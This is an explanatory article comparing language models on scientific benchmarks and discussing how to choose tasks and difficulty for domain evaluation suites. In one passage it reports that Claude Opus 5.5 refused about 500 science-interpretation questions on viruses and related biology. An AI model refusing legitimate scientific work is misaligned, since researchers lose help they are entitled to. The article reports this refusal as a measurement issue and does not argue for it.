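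Some weaknesses disappear when a model reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek's V3.1 and R1 share a base model, but R1 reasons explicitly first. One scenario asks whether a molecule satisfies Lipinski's rule of five, a set of limits on properties such as molecular mass that helps chemists judge whether a drug could work as a pill. V3.1 got 13 of 20 questions right and R1 got all 20. The rule is standard in medicinal chemistry textbooks, so V3.1's errors probably came from misapplying it rather than from not having learned it.

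Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high brought smaller gains, except in chemistry, where its score rose from 0.53 to 0.60. The score went from 0.70 to 0.69 in biology, from 0.74 to 0.75 in materials and from 0.58 to 0.60 in physics.

Models from different companies tended to fail on the same tasks. Song and colleagues compared GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in chemistry and physics the correlation between any two models' scores across scenarios was above 0.8. In one scenario, about making metal-organic frameworks (porous crystals that can store gases), all four models made the same mistake on four of the 22 questions. If each model got 70% of such questions right and their errors were unrelated, all four would be wrong together on fewer than one question in a hundred.

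The researchers suspect that the models share errors because their training data is similar. A wrong answer key or an unusually tempting wrong answer would produce the same pattern, so shared errors alone don't show that training data is the cause. Whatever the cause, taking the majority answer from several models is unlikely to help much on these questions.

### Equal totals and different strengths in the life sciences

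SDE shows one model doing well and badly within a single field. *LifeSciBench*, which OpenAI released in June 2026, shows that two models with almost the same total score can have different strengths. Liu, Ho and colleagues gave five models 750 research problems written by working scientists. They call each problem a task, but the usual term is item. A model passes an item if it earns at least 70% of its rubric points, and the model's mean score also includes partial credit.

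GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised model for the life sciences, came first with a mean score of 0.576 and a pass rate of 36.1%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were nearly level, with mean scores of 0.519 and 0.515 and pass rates of 25.7% and 23.6%. Yet Gemini alone had the best score on 214 of the 750 items. GPT-Rosalind had the best score on 386, which leaves at most 150 on which GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 or Grok 4.3 could have led.

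GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Gemini in total but led on far fewer items, probably because GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind come from the same company and have similar strengths, so the stronger of the two usually leads where either does well. A laboratory that already uses GPT-Rosalind might therefore gain more by adding Gemini than by adding GPT-5.5, even though GPT-5.5 ranks higher overall. Gemini led more often on some difficult items that require exact outputs, such as sequences and designed pieces of DNA. Some leads on single items must be luck, since a model's score on the same item can vary between attempts, but luck probably doesn't explain all 214.

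The pass rates also depended strongly on the kind of work and on what the model received with the question. The table combines figures from the paper and OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026).

| Items | GPT-5.5 pass rate | GPT-Rosalind pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 25.7% | 36.1% |
| Text only | 29.9% | 45.1% |
| With attached files or web links | 21.9% | 28.1% |
| Relating laboratory evidence to patients | 36.8% | 57.7% |
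| Communicating science (9 items) | 56.3% | 71.1% |

GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.5 by 15 points on text-only items, but by only 6 on items with files or links. These attachments include figures, spreadsheets, sequence files and molecular structures, and just over half of the items have at least one. GPT-Rosalind was also weaker in analysis (a 30.3% pass rate) and in design and optimisation (30.7%).

GPT-Rosalind did even worse on items that need exact answers, passing 14.8% of those requiring a number and 24.0% of those requiring a sequence or structure. OpenAI cautions that marking is probably stricter on these items, because a small calculation or formatting error can push an answer below the pass mark, whereas an essay with one wrong sentence can still pass. But strict marking is reasonable for this kind of work, because a scientist who orders DNA with one wrong letter may have to start again.

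Specialisation barely improved these exact outputs. GPT-Rosalind scored 0.086 higher than GPT-5.5 on rubric criteria about explaining mechanisms and 0.079 higher on those about designing experiments, but only 0.001 higher on those about generating constructs, such as designed stretches of DNA. A developer looking only at the rise in the overall pass rate, from 25.7% to 36.1%, would miss that this weakness had hardly changed.

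### Olympiad chemistry and laboratory figures

Weak spots also appear on tests where models match the best human competitors. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models released between December 2025 and May 2026 on the theory papers of thirteen science olympiads for school students. Language models marked the open answers with the official rubrics, a method the researchers had checked against scores from former olympiad gold medallists. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29.45 out of 30 on the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, just above the human winner's 29.2. On the chemistry olympiad of the same year it scored 48.95 out of 60, far above the gold medal threshold of 36.6 but well short of the winner's 57.1.

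Zhao and colleagues then sorted the questions by topic and pooled the results of all the models. The models scored 78.4% on physical chemistry, which covers subjects such as energy and reaction rates, but 34.7% on stereochemistry, the study of how a molecule's atoms are arranged in space. This arrangement can matter a great deal, since mirror-image molecules have the same atoms and bonds but can act differently in the body. Because every model answered each question, there are far fewer stereochemistry questions than answers, and a few very hard ones could account for much of the gap.

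One question in the 2025 chemistry olympiad asked for the main product of an aldol reaction, a standard way to join two carbon chains, and for the arrangement of atoms as the product forms. Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised the type of reaction and described it fluently, but it mistook one starting material for a more common compound and put the attached groups in the wrong positions. It got 0 out of 15 points for the arrangement and 0 out of 4 for the product.

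Biology had a similar split. Across the models, the score was 91.4% on biochemistry but 64.3% on interpreting experimental data.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (SEE; Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests only how well models interpret data. It has 1,116 questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science, most of them with images such as gels, spectra and microscope pictures. The November 2026 version reports results for 28 models, including some of the newest. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at 54.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 53.7%, although both score about 96% on GPQA Diamond.

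Claude Opus 5.5 ranked low, at 30.6%, but 500 of its 774 errors were refusals to answer. Anthropic's models decline some questions about viruses and related biology, and SEE marks these as wrong, as in Claude Fable 5's GPQA Diamond result. Opus 5.5 correctly answered 342 of the 616 questions it attempted, or 55.5%. This doesn't make it the best model, since those questions may have been easier for other models too. But its total is a poor measure of its understanding of science, as its scores of 44.8% in organic chemistry and 12.2% in biochemistry reflect. The refusals are a real limitation for a biochemist, but a chemist choosing by the total would wrongly pass over a competitive model.

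SEE's average scores are similar across fields, at 35.6% for chemistry, 34.7% for biology and 31.8% for materials science. Its 17 sub-fields range from 27.8% for organic and polymer materials to 41.6% for organic chemistry. This range is much narrower than GPT-5's on SDE, partly because SEE's scores are averaged over 28 models and partly because each sub-field, like an MMLU subject, mixes many kinds of work, so its average can hide a specific failure.

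### Matching published research

The tests above have answers that their builders already know. *NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether coding agents, models that write and run programs on their own, can match published research. Its 90 problems come from papers published in Nature-family journals between 2022 and 2025. Each paper claimed the best result so far on a computational problem, for example in protein biology or molecular design. The agent gets the data and a description of the problem but not the paper's method. It has four hours, usually one graphics processor, and no web search.

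Each paper measures success differently, so the researchers convert every result to a relative gap:

g = (m − m*) / |m*|

where m is the agent's result and m* the published one, with the sign reversed if lower values are better. If a paper reports an accuracy of 0.80 and the agent reaches 0.76, g is −0.05. An agent matches the published result if g is at least 0.

Claude Opus 4.7, the best of twelve agents, matched or beat the published result on 47.8% of the problems and beat it by more than 10% on 17.8%. Rates varied widely by field. The median rate among ten agents was 60.0% in relational reasoning, 37.5% in protein biology, 35.5% in cellular data, 26.9% in physical modelling, 18.2% in molecular design and 17.9% in biomedical modelling. The 60.0% figure is only three problems out of five, so the range of 17.9% to 37.5% across the other five fields is a safer guide.

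All ten agents found roughly the same fields easy and hard, as the models in SDE did. The agents may share weaknesses, but the published results in some fields may also be harder to match in four hours. The researchers checked part of this by giving two agents the original paper and telling them to reproduce its method. Claude Opus 4.6 came within 5% of the published result, or exceeded it, on 30 of the 90 problems, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so on 21. Without the paper, Opus 4.6 had matched or beaten the published result on 33 problems (36.7%). The comparison is rough because the agents given the paper also had to use its method, but knowing that method wasn't enough for either agent to match the published results on most problems.

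### Missing knowledge, missing tools or harder questions

These three explanations have different remedies. If a model lacks knowledge, a developer can train it on more material from the field. If it lacks tools, a laboratory can provide them without changing the model. If the questions are simply harder, the score may reflect the difficulty of the test more than the model's ability.

The best evidence for missing knowledge comes from *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in materials science. It compares an open model from Alibaba before and after its builders adapted it to the field. The model's score rose from 36.7% to 55.4%, which is within the margin of error of GPT-6 Astra's 53.7%. Since the starting model was the same, the additional training must have caused the gain, but some of it could come from practice with this type of question and not from new knowledge of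 materials.

In SEE, by contrast, the four science-specialised models averaged 25.0%, while the 24 general models averaged 37.3%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the groups also differ in size and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of specialisation. Still, it suggests that specialised training doesn't make up for weaker general ability.

Other results suggest that models often have the relevant facts but use them badly. GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the rubric points on 109 LifeSciBench items that it passed less than 20% of the time. In the aldol example, the model likewise named the right reaction but applied it to the wrong molecule. In NatureBench, failure to understand the problem accounted for only 3.1% of unsuccessful runs. The most common cause, at 45.1%, was choosing an unsuitable method. Those failures may well involve a lack of expert knowledge, but of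 a kind that is hard to test with factual questions.

The 17-point drop in GPT-Rosalind's pass rate on LifeSciBench items with files suggests that working with tools and files causes failures, but those items may be harder for other reasons. Experiments that change only the tools or the form of the input are more convincing. Zhao and colleagues gave twelve models three versions of the same 12 olympiad questions that depend on an image. The models averaged 72.75% with the image, 71.73% with an accurate description in words, and 49.85% with neither. Seeing the image was therefore not the main obstacle on these questions. In chemistry, however, the models scored five points higher with the image than with the description, probably because words are a poor substitute for a drawing of a molecule.

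Han and colleagues let eleven models use web search, and ten of these could also run code. All eleven improved. Qwen3.8 Flash, a smaller model from Alibaba, rose from 36.6% to 45.5%, and GPT-5.5 from 41.3% to 48.9%. The strongest models gained much less. GPT-6 Astra corrected 53 answers but changed 52 right ones to wrong, for a net gain of one. A lack of general tools therefore explains little of the remaining gap for the best models. When tools led models to a wrong answer, the most common reason (47.8% of cases) was that they gave too much weight to what they found and too little to the experiment in the question.

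Specialised software could still matter, because SEE provided none. *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (2026) argues that it does matter for interpreting spectra, where finding a structure means searching among many candidates. The paper compares a plain language model with an agent that has specialised tools, and gives both the same molecular formula and raw spectra so that the tools account for the difference in results. Computing resources are also a constraint, and in NatureBench 24.4% of unsuccessful runs failed mainly because they ran out of time or computing power.

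Differences in difficulty explain part of the gaps. Models in ScienceArena scored 86.6% on analytical chemistry and spectroscopy, while GPT-5 got 0.23 on SDE's NMR questions. These are different models, but the questions also differ. An olympiad question breaks the analysis of a spectrum into steps and gives points for each, whereas SDE asks directly for the structure. Song and colleagues also included scenarios that human experts would struggle to do without software, such as predicting the electron arrangement of a metal compound from its structure alone, so a low score on these doesn't show that a model is worse than a chemist.

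Answer format also matters, because guessing helps on multiple-choice questions but hardly ever when the answer is a structure. Formatting errors, however, seem to be a minor cause of failure. *SciDesignBench* (2026) asks models to design things such as alloys, heat exchangers and drug doses that meet given targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result in the paper's main comparison, 29.0%, and in most areas models gave correctly formatted answers far more often than successful ones.

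Models that score almost the same on general tests can differ widely on a specialised task. *MolQuest* (2026) tests whether models can find molecular structures from spectra. Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 between 20% and 30%. The preview version of Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 are almost level on MMLU-Pro, so a chemist who relied on that test would have had no reason to prefer either. Difficulty alone cannot explain the gap, since both models faced the same questions. *MolQuest* suggests that Google trained its models on more spectra paired with structures, which would mean the other models lack knowledge, but this is a guess about training data that Google hasn't published.

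The causes of failure probably differ by task. Tasks involving exact sequences and spatial arrangements seem to need precision that neither general reasoning nor general tools supply. Performance on spectra seems to depend heavily on training, and perhaps on specialised software. For other tasks, such as molecular design in NatureBench, the evidence doesn't show whether the failures came from a weak agent or a short time limit.

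### Which weaknesses newer models have closed

SEE gives the best view of recent progress because it tested successive models from the same companies on the same questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the number of questions in brackets.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions (1,116) | 45.2 | 54.9 | 48.7 | 53.7 |
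| Organic chemistry (230) | 50.9 | 61.7 | 53.0 | 61.7 |
| Analytical chemistry (440) | 48.2 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 56.8 |
| Physical chemistry (337) | 46.0 | 51.0 | 41.8 | 44.2 |
| Organic and polymer materials (188) | 39.9 | 46.8 | 37.2 | 40.4 |

Both companies' models improved in every row, but they gained most where they were already strong. The gap between scores in organic chemistry and in organic and polymer materials grew from 11.0 to 14.9 points for Google's models and from 15.8 to 21.3 for OpenAI's. GPT-6 Astra is better overall than its predecessor, but its scores are more uneven.

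Newer models may also misread images less often. Han and colleagues used language models to sort errors by cause and had experts review the labels. The share of errors caused by imprecise reading of images fell from 35.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, and from 36.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 23.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the fall could come from differences in labelling between batches of models, since even Intern-S1 Pro, the weakest model in the study, has a share of only 21.8%.

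Models have become considerably better at finding structures from spectra. On MolQuest, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 20% and 30%, while its successor Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.3% and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash 51.5%. Even the best model on MolQuest got about half the structures wrong. SDE's scores stop at models from 2025, so they don't show whether GPT-5's successors have improved as much on its NMR questions.

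LifeSciBench results have changed little between the two latest OpenAI models with published figures. Vellum, a software company that compared the launch results, lists 60.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't specify whether these are mean scores or pass rates. GPT-5.5 had a mean score of 51.9% and a pass rate of 25.7%, so the newer results are either about eight points higher or more than double, depending on the measure. A single total cannot show whether the newer models still do poorly on tasks that involve attached files or exact sequences.

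The newest models ScienceArena tested date from May 2026, so its stereochemistry result may already be out of date. NatureBench tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but none of the models released in the autumn. On FrontierMat, which included newer models, GPT-6 Astra earned 53.7% of the available points and Claude Opus 5.5 earned 47.3%. Scores in the different areas of materials science it covers ranged from 32.2% to 65.2%.

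## Choosing the tasks of a domain suite

The best model on MolQuest finds only about half of the molecular structures. That score is useful to a chemist who needs structures from spectra, but it doesn't show why the model fails on the other half or what else it does badly. A suite needs several tasks to show this, and the choice of tasks largely determines what it can reveal.

### What a single task leaves out

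A narrow benchmark can hold hundreds of items of one kind, which makes its score precise, but it doesn't show a model's strengths and weaknesses across different tasks. GPT-5 did well on SDE's retrosynthesis questions and badly on its NMR questions, so a benchmark of either task alone would have misrepresented the model's overall ability in chemistry.

A narrow benchmark can also saturate quickly, because models only have to improve at one kind of work to reach its top scores. *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, March 2025) introduced a test of how well AI agents analyse biological data. By June 2026, Liu and colleagues described it as mostly saturated by the leading models. This is weak evidence, because they were presenting a rival benchmark and gave no scores, but saturation within fifteen months would not be unusual. Tasks in a suite tend to saturate at different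 times, so the builders can replace one while the others still distinguish between models.

A single score also doesn't show whether a model failed because it lacked knowledge, because of the format or because it lacked tools. Adding a second, closely related task often helps. In *FlowBench*, a 2026 benchmark for agents that analyse biological data, some requests name the software to use, while others give only the data and the biological goal. *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, by Cribbs, reports that most of the 23 models tested scored at or near 100% when the request named the software, but only 44% to 57% when it didn't. Comparing the two kinds of request showed that the models could build an analysis but often couldn't choose the method, which neither kind would have shown alone.

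Hints can help distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to apply it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 recorded decisions from real work in drug discovery and genomics. The agents received the records that existed at the time and had to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met just over 40% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it.

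### A small suite for fusion research

*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, October 2026) presents a suite for inertial confinement fusion, in which a driver such as a powerful laser crushes a capsule of hydrogen fuel until the nuclei fuse. The field combines laser physics, fluid dynamics, nuclear reactions and precision engineering, and its experiments are expensive and infrequent.

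The team, from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the chip company NVIDIA, assembled 250 questions, with answers, from scientists at Los Alamos. Two fusion researchers independently checked each question. When they disagreed about a question, the team reworded it or added context, while trying not to give the answer away. The questions cover ten topics, with 11 to 34 questions each, and nearly all fall into four types: explanations, numerical calculations, derivations and writing down the right equation.

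The team tested 22 models without internet access. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score, 69.2 out of 100, but its scores ranged from 88.9 on plasma equations to 55.0 on fusion concepts. Scores also differed by type of answer. Muse Glimmer, an open model, scored 70.1 on derivations and 34.1 on explanations, so a physicist might trust it with algebra but not with explaining a surprising experimental result.

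To test whether missing knowledge caused the low scores, Radha and colleagues also let two models consult the literature. The score of Gemma 4, Google's small open model, rose from 34.7 to about 49, while GPT-5.4's went from 63.2 to at most 64.5, a change within the margin of error. Gemma 4 apparently lacked knowledge that GPT-5.4 already had, and GPT-5.4's remaining errors must mostly have other causes.

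Specialised training helped with some types of question much more than others. The team trained an open model on about 1.3 million scientific documents and then on questions with worked answers, which raised its score by 10.7 points to about 40. Its score rose by 18.4 points on explanations but only 4.4 on numerical calculations, the hardest type for every model. It also did worse than before on 53 of the 250 questions.

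Radha and colleagues acknowledge that the suite covers a small fraction of the field's physics, and that experts who write questions tend to ask about established knowledge, which leaves out areas where the science is unsettled. The topics also overlap. Fuel compression, for instance, appears under laser-plasma interactions, hydrodynamics and thermodynamics, so a low score in one of these topics doesn't isolate one weakness. The ten topics and four question types make 40 combinations, with about six questions each on average. The suite can therefore show that a model is weak at calculation or at hydrodynamics, but it can hardly show that the model is weak at calculations in hydrodynamics.

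### How builders usually choose tasks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks to see how well the benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. They began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for benchmarks of language models left 2,189 papers, and screening with GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522. Twenty-nine specialists checked those, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

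Their figures are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain English. About 41% included invented tasks, and 28.5% used only invented tasks. 42.6% took data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing sources.

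Exams can be a poor source of tasks even when their questions are good. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model will handle awkward numbers.

The items in any benchmark are a sample of those its builders could have used. Of the 445 benchmarks, 55.2% used at least some targeted sampling, in which builders map out the possible items and deliberately choose among them, and 17.1% used some random sampling. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever dataset is at hand. The total share that used any convenience sampling is unclear, because one passage of the paper gives 27.0% as the total and another gives 27.0% in addition to the 12.3%.

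Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for builders. The points that bear on the choice of tasks are:

- Define precisely what the benchmark measures, and state what it leaves out.
- If the ability has several parts, measure each part separately.
- Sample items so that they represent the whole range of possible items.
- Explain why these tasks are evidence of the ability as defined.
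- If the items come from an older dataset, report that dataset's weaknesses.

The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those published in specialised scientific journals. It therefore describes mainstream academic practice, and its percentages may not hold for domain suites.

### From a survey to a grid of tasks

LifeSciBench is not part of the review, but its construction follows much of the checklist. Liu and colleagues wanted to measure whether models can do realistic research work in the life sciences. They narrowed this to self-contained problems that a model answers once, without asking the user for clarification. They deliberately left some questions slightly open to test whether a model can judge how much detail a scientist would need.

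The paper maps the field into seven workflows, based on a survey that asked practising scientists which kinds of work they do most often in applied research. Its account of the survey doesn't give the number of scientists or the questions they answered.

| Workflow | Typical work |
|---|---|
| Evidence handling | Extracting and comparing findings from papers, figures and documents |
| Analysis | Statistical and computational work on experimental data |
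| Design and optimisation | Designing molecules, experiments and protocols |
| Scientific reasoning | Explaining mechanisms and weighing hypotheses |
| Validation and operations | Troubleshooting, quality control and planning |
| Translation | Relating laboratory evidence to patients |
| Scientific communication | Explaining findings to a particular audience |

A survey of frequent work can miss rare but important tasks. Builders may catch more of these by starting from research projects, as SDE's builders did, or by asking experts which tasks are worth testing. Google used experts to choose the tasks for CURIE, a benchmark in which models work from long scientific papers. *Evaluating progress of LLMs on scientific problem-solving* (Venugopalan, 2025) reports that specialists defined ten tasks across six disciplines and helped find the papers and write the answers. But a small group of experts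 may favour its own interests, which a broad survey would dilute.

LifeSciBench's second dimension is subject, which it divides into seven domains: genomics, medicinal chemistry, protein science, molecular and cell biology, assays and screening, computational biology, and clinical science. Crossing these with the seven workflows gives a grid of 49 cells. Builders can use the grid to see where they lack items and to distinguish a model that is weak at genomics from one that is weak at designing experiments.

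The 750 items average about 15 per cell but are spread unevenly, with only nine for scientific communication across all seven domains. The two dimensions also partly overlap, since the translation workflow has much in common with the clinical science domain. A grid with fewer cells would have had more items in each but mixed more kinds of work together.

Liu and colleagues recruited 173 scientists to fill the grid, who wrote just over four items each on average. Each had a doctorate in a relevant field and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. One of the analysis items supplies measurements of gene activity across a slide of cervical cancer tissue. The model must group the measured spots into four clusters, identify the main cell type in each, and recommend one or two targeted treatments for the patient.

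Items were reviewed while they were being written. Each accepted item went through an average of six automated checks, run by its author, and at least two rounds of expert review, and could be revised any number of times. Reviewers checked that the marking criteria matched the question, the facts were right, and the problem required more than looking something up. Each item also needed either a verifiable answer or agreement among at least 90% of the specialists consulted.

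The 90% rule makes the items easier to mark fairly, but it excludes problems on which good scientists disagree, and research includes many of these. LifeSciBench is therefore probably weighted towards settled questions, as Radha and colleagues suspect their fusion suite is.

### What a panel of experts can judge

After this review, 453 other experts who had not written items judged the finished problems. Of these experts, 97% had doctorates, and they averaged 12 years of experience. They rated whether the items were realistic, tested the right skills, had a sound scientific basis and were useful for evaluating models. Between 96.5% and 98.3% agreed on each point.

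The paper reports that 86.8% of respondents strongly agreed that the items were realistic, while OpenAI's announcement gives 90.4%. The two documents match on every other rating, and the difference is too small to matter much.

The ratings are good evidence of face validity, meaning that a test looks right to people who know the work. A language model or a non-specialist could easily write a biology problem that sounds plausible but that no scientist would ever face, and hundreds of experienced people would probably notice.

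Judging items one at a time, though, cannot establish content validity, because an expert who finds every problem realistic may not notice that a whole kind of work is missing. To check for such gaps, the panel would need to compare the grid with the work they do in a typical week. Realism also cannot establish predictive validity. Liu and colleagues accept this and propose comparing scores with the results of using models in live research.

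Ratings this high could also mean that the panel wasn't critical enough. To check this, the same experts could have rated a blind mixture of LifeSciBench items, GPQA questions and deliberately unrealistic problems. If they had rated the unrealistic problems much lower, their approval of the rest would mean more. One company, Tacit, coordinated the paid task authors, reviewers and panel, and some of its staff are co-authors of the paper. The ratings may still be right, but the panel was less independent than its separation from the task authors suggests.

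Experts' ratings can also serve as a filter. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark on laboratory procedures, had at least two scientists with doctorates rate each problem. It kept only the 149 problems that received one of the top two ratings for relevance, soundness, accurate marking criteria and overall quality. This filtering probably improves the quality of the problems, but it also guarantees that the remaining ones have high ratings, so those ratings no longer count as separate evidence of quality.

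### Assembling a suite from existing questions

Recruiting hundreds of scientists is slow and expensive, and few laboratories could do it for every specialty. *SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a benchmark on request from existing questions. Its method depends on an ontology, a catalogue that places narrower concepts under broader ones, such as organic chemistry under chemistry.

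A language model first picks 641 scientific concepts from the ontology, each about as broad as a textbook chapter. A smaller model then labels every question in a large collection with the concepts it involves. This labelling happens only once, and every later benchmark reuses the labels.

In one system, a user asks for a benchmark on a topic such as pericyclic reactions, a class of organic reactions, and several language models rank concepts by their relevance to it. The top concepts for this topic included ring compounds and ring formation. The system collects the questions labelled with the relevant concepts and sorts them by number of matches, with the most first. The models then use binary search to find where questions stop being relevant, repeatedly halving the part of the list that must contain the boundary. This takes only a few checks but assumes that relevance falls steadily down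 the list. The system then draws a sample of the relevant questions with a similar spread of difficulty and turns it into multiple-choice questions.

Gu and colleagues tested the method on six chemistry subfields from ChemBench, an expert-curated test, and five health subfields from MMLU-Pro. For each subfield, they ranked ten models on these reference questions and computed the correlation between this ranking and the rankings from other tests, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

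SciCustom gave the closest ranking for ten of the 11 subfields, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.89. For technical chemistry, its correlation was 0.86, while that of GPQA Diamond was 0.03, so GPQA scores were almost no help in choosing among these ten models for that subfield. With only ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could plausibly be due to chance, so SciCustom's lower correlations, such as 0.42 for materials science, are weak evidence that it ranks models well.

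For materials science, Gu and colleagues compared the ChemBench questions with a second expert-curated test, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.31. Either result could be partly noise, but the two groups of experts may also have different ideas of what the field includes. An automatic method cannot resolve such a disagreement, and it could only be as good as the reference it is compared with. The health references, for example, are exam-style questions from a broad benchmark, so agreement with them is weak evidence about clinical work.

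Three master's students judged 50 of the chemistry questions, and their ratings averaged 0.92 for correctness but 0.70 for relevance, so roughly three in ten were off topic. SciCustom also cannot test work for which nobody has written questions. Its catalogue covers mostly biomedicine and chemistry, and omits mathematics and theoretical physics. It can therefore produce a first ranking for a specialty with little effort, but it cannot replace a survey of the work.

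### Why more questions may not help

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs* that collecting as many questions as possible can make a benchmark worse, because new questions often repeat topics it already covers. The repeated topics then dominate the score, while other topics may still have no questions.

Comp-Comp, a method for building domain benchmarks, aims to cover a field completely with little repetition. It converts each passage of the field's source material, and each question, into a point in a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then estimates how densely the points fill each region. Where there is much source material but few questions, it writes new questions to fill the gap. It also leaves out source material that is distributed too much like what it already has.

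Chen and colleagues used this to build PolyBench, which has 24,883 questions about a university's staff, courses and departments. In one test they cut a set of 24,591 questions to 424, and the ranking of five models did not change. This supports their argument, although some of the models' scores were so far apart that almost any sample would have ranked them correctly.

Their evidence from medicine is weaker. They cut a set of 1,273 medical exam questions to 28, and one model's accuracy rose from 68.4% to 78.6%. They treat this as a success, but the higher score doesn't show that the shorter test is better. With 28 questions, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, so the result is compatible with no change.

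Comp-Comp suits fields whose knowledge is mostly fixed and easy to collect, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It also measures how well questions cover a field's texts, which isn't the same as covering its work. A question about how NMR spectroscopy works and a problem that supplies a spectrum to interpret could lie close together in such a space, although they test very different skills. In a domain suite, the method could help remove near-duplicates within a cell of the grid, but people who know the work have to choose the cells.

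### Tasks taken from real work

A suite can also take its tasks from scientists' own requests. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) work for K-Dense, a company whose online AI agent carries out scientific work. For *K-Bench*, they drew 200 sessions at random from about 18,000 and kept the first message of each, word for word, with any attached files. Some models refuse certain requests, so the team used only the 178 that all nine tested models completed.

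Using real user requests gives a suite the mix of work that users bring, including vague requests and messy files, so its builders don't have to guess how common each kind of work is. In Brueckner and colleagues' suite, 70% of the requests had at least one attachment. The trade-off is that their suite has no reference answers or comparison with human experts, and its items are not public.

A random sample of requests also reflects who uses the product and what they think an AI agent can do, so it doesn't represent science as a whole. Only 17 of the 178 requests concern chemistry, drugs or materials, against 59 in the life sciences and 59 in clinical work and health. Scientists who don't expect help with spectra won't upload any, so the benchmark will contain few, even if reading spectra is a large part of their job. Dropping requests that at least one model refused probably also removes some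 sensitive biology. Randomly sampling requests is a good way to learn what current users need, but a suite meant to find unknown weaknesses also needs tasks that users rarely bring.

BenchBench-Protocol and LabBench are a compromise. The items in BenchBench-Protocol come from changes that scientists made to published procedures, and those in LabBench come from decisions that laboratories made. The work is real, and having a record of what the scientists did makes marking easier. But laboratories record only some of their decisions, and a recorded decision isn't always the best one.

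### Whose research, and whose models

The people who write a suite's items also decide what counts as the field. Everyone who wrote items for LifeSciBench had worked in biotechnology or pharmaceuticals, and OpenAI says they had direct experience of drug discovery programmes. None of the seven domains is ecology, plant science or evolutionary biology, and OpenAI acknowledges that many specialties are outside the benchmark's scope. A high score is therefore evidence about drug discovery and related work, and a plant biologist should be careful about relying on it, despite the benchmark's broad name.

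Wider recruitment helps with this. *BioEVAL* (2026), a suite for bioengineering, has 608 items from research groups at many institutions worldwide. Its builders planned for 11 subfields and looked at how common each one is at leading research institutions, a rough check on whether the categories match the field. Some groups submitted items that fitted none of the 11, a sign that the list had gaps. The suite's contributors come from research institutions, though, so its items may be a weaker test of industrial work.

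A separate concern is that a suite's builder may also sell one of the models being tested. OpenAI says in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* that it designed LifeSciBench to measure and improve that model's usefulness, and GPT-Rosalind came first. Three of the five models in the paper were OpenAI's, and none was Anthropic's. Liu and colleagues disclose that OpenAI built the test and made some of the models.

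A developer's choice of tasks can favour its own model without any dishonesty. For example, one that wants to serve drug companies will train its model on the kinds of work they do, and will naturally choose the same kinds of work for its benchmark. Its model may then do better than it would on another developer's selection.

The published results include findings unfavourable to OpenAI, such as GPT-Rosalind's lack of progress on designed DNA. These findings are reasons to trust the reporting, but they don't show that a different choice of tasks would give the same ranking.

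Companies that don't make models can also have an interest in the results. K-Dense sells a service that gives models extra databases and tools, so it benefits if models without them look inadequate. K-Bench ran the models without these extras, and no model met the standard for acceptable work in all three judges' assessments. The result may well be right despite the company's interest.

OpenAI has since released another suite, with 100 routine laboratory tasks. Its November 2026 announcement, *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, describes the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders could check the choice of tasks in suites like these by sorting the items themselves and running models from every major developer. To check LifeSciBench, they would first need the items, because Brueckner and colleagues list only the report as public. Liu and colleagues say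 that licensing, privacy and biological safety may limit what they release.

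## Setting difficulty levels

A task that matters to a field can still do little to distinguish models if its items are all too easy or all too hard. Scores saturate near the top of the scale when items are too easy, and when they are too hard, every model scores close to zero or the guessing rate, which is called a floor effect. *SciKnowEval* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested 26 models on protein sequence design, but their designs had almost no similarity to the reference proteins, so the task could not show which model was best. A suite with several levels of difficulty per task stays useful for longer, because its harder items can still separate models after scores on the easy ones have saturated.

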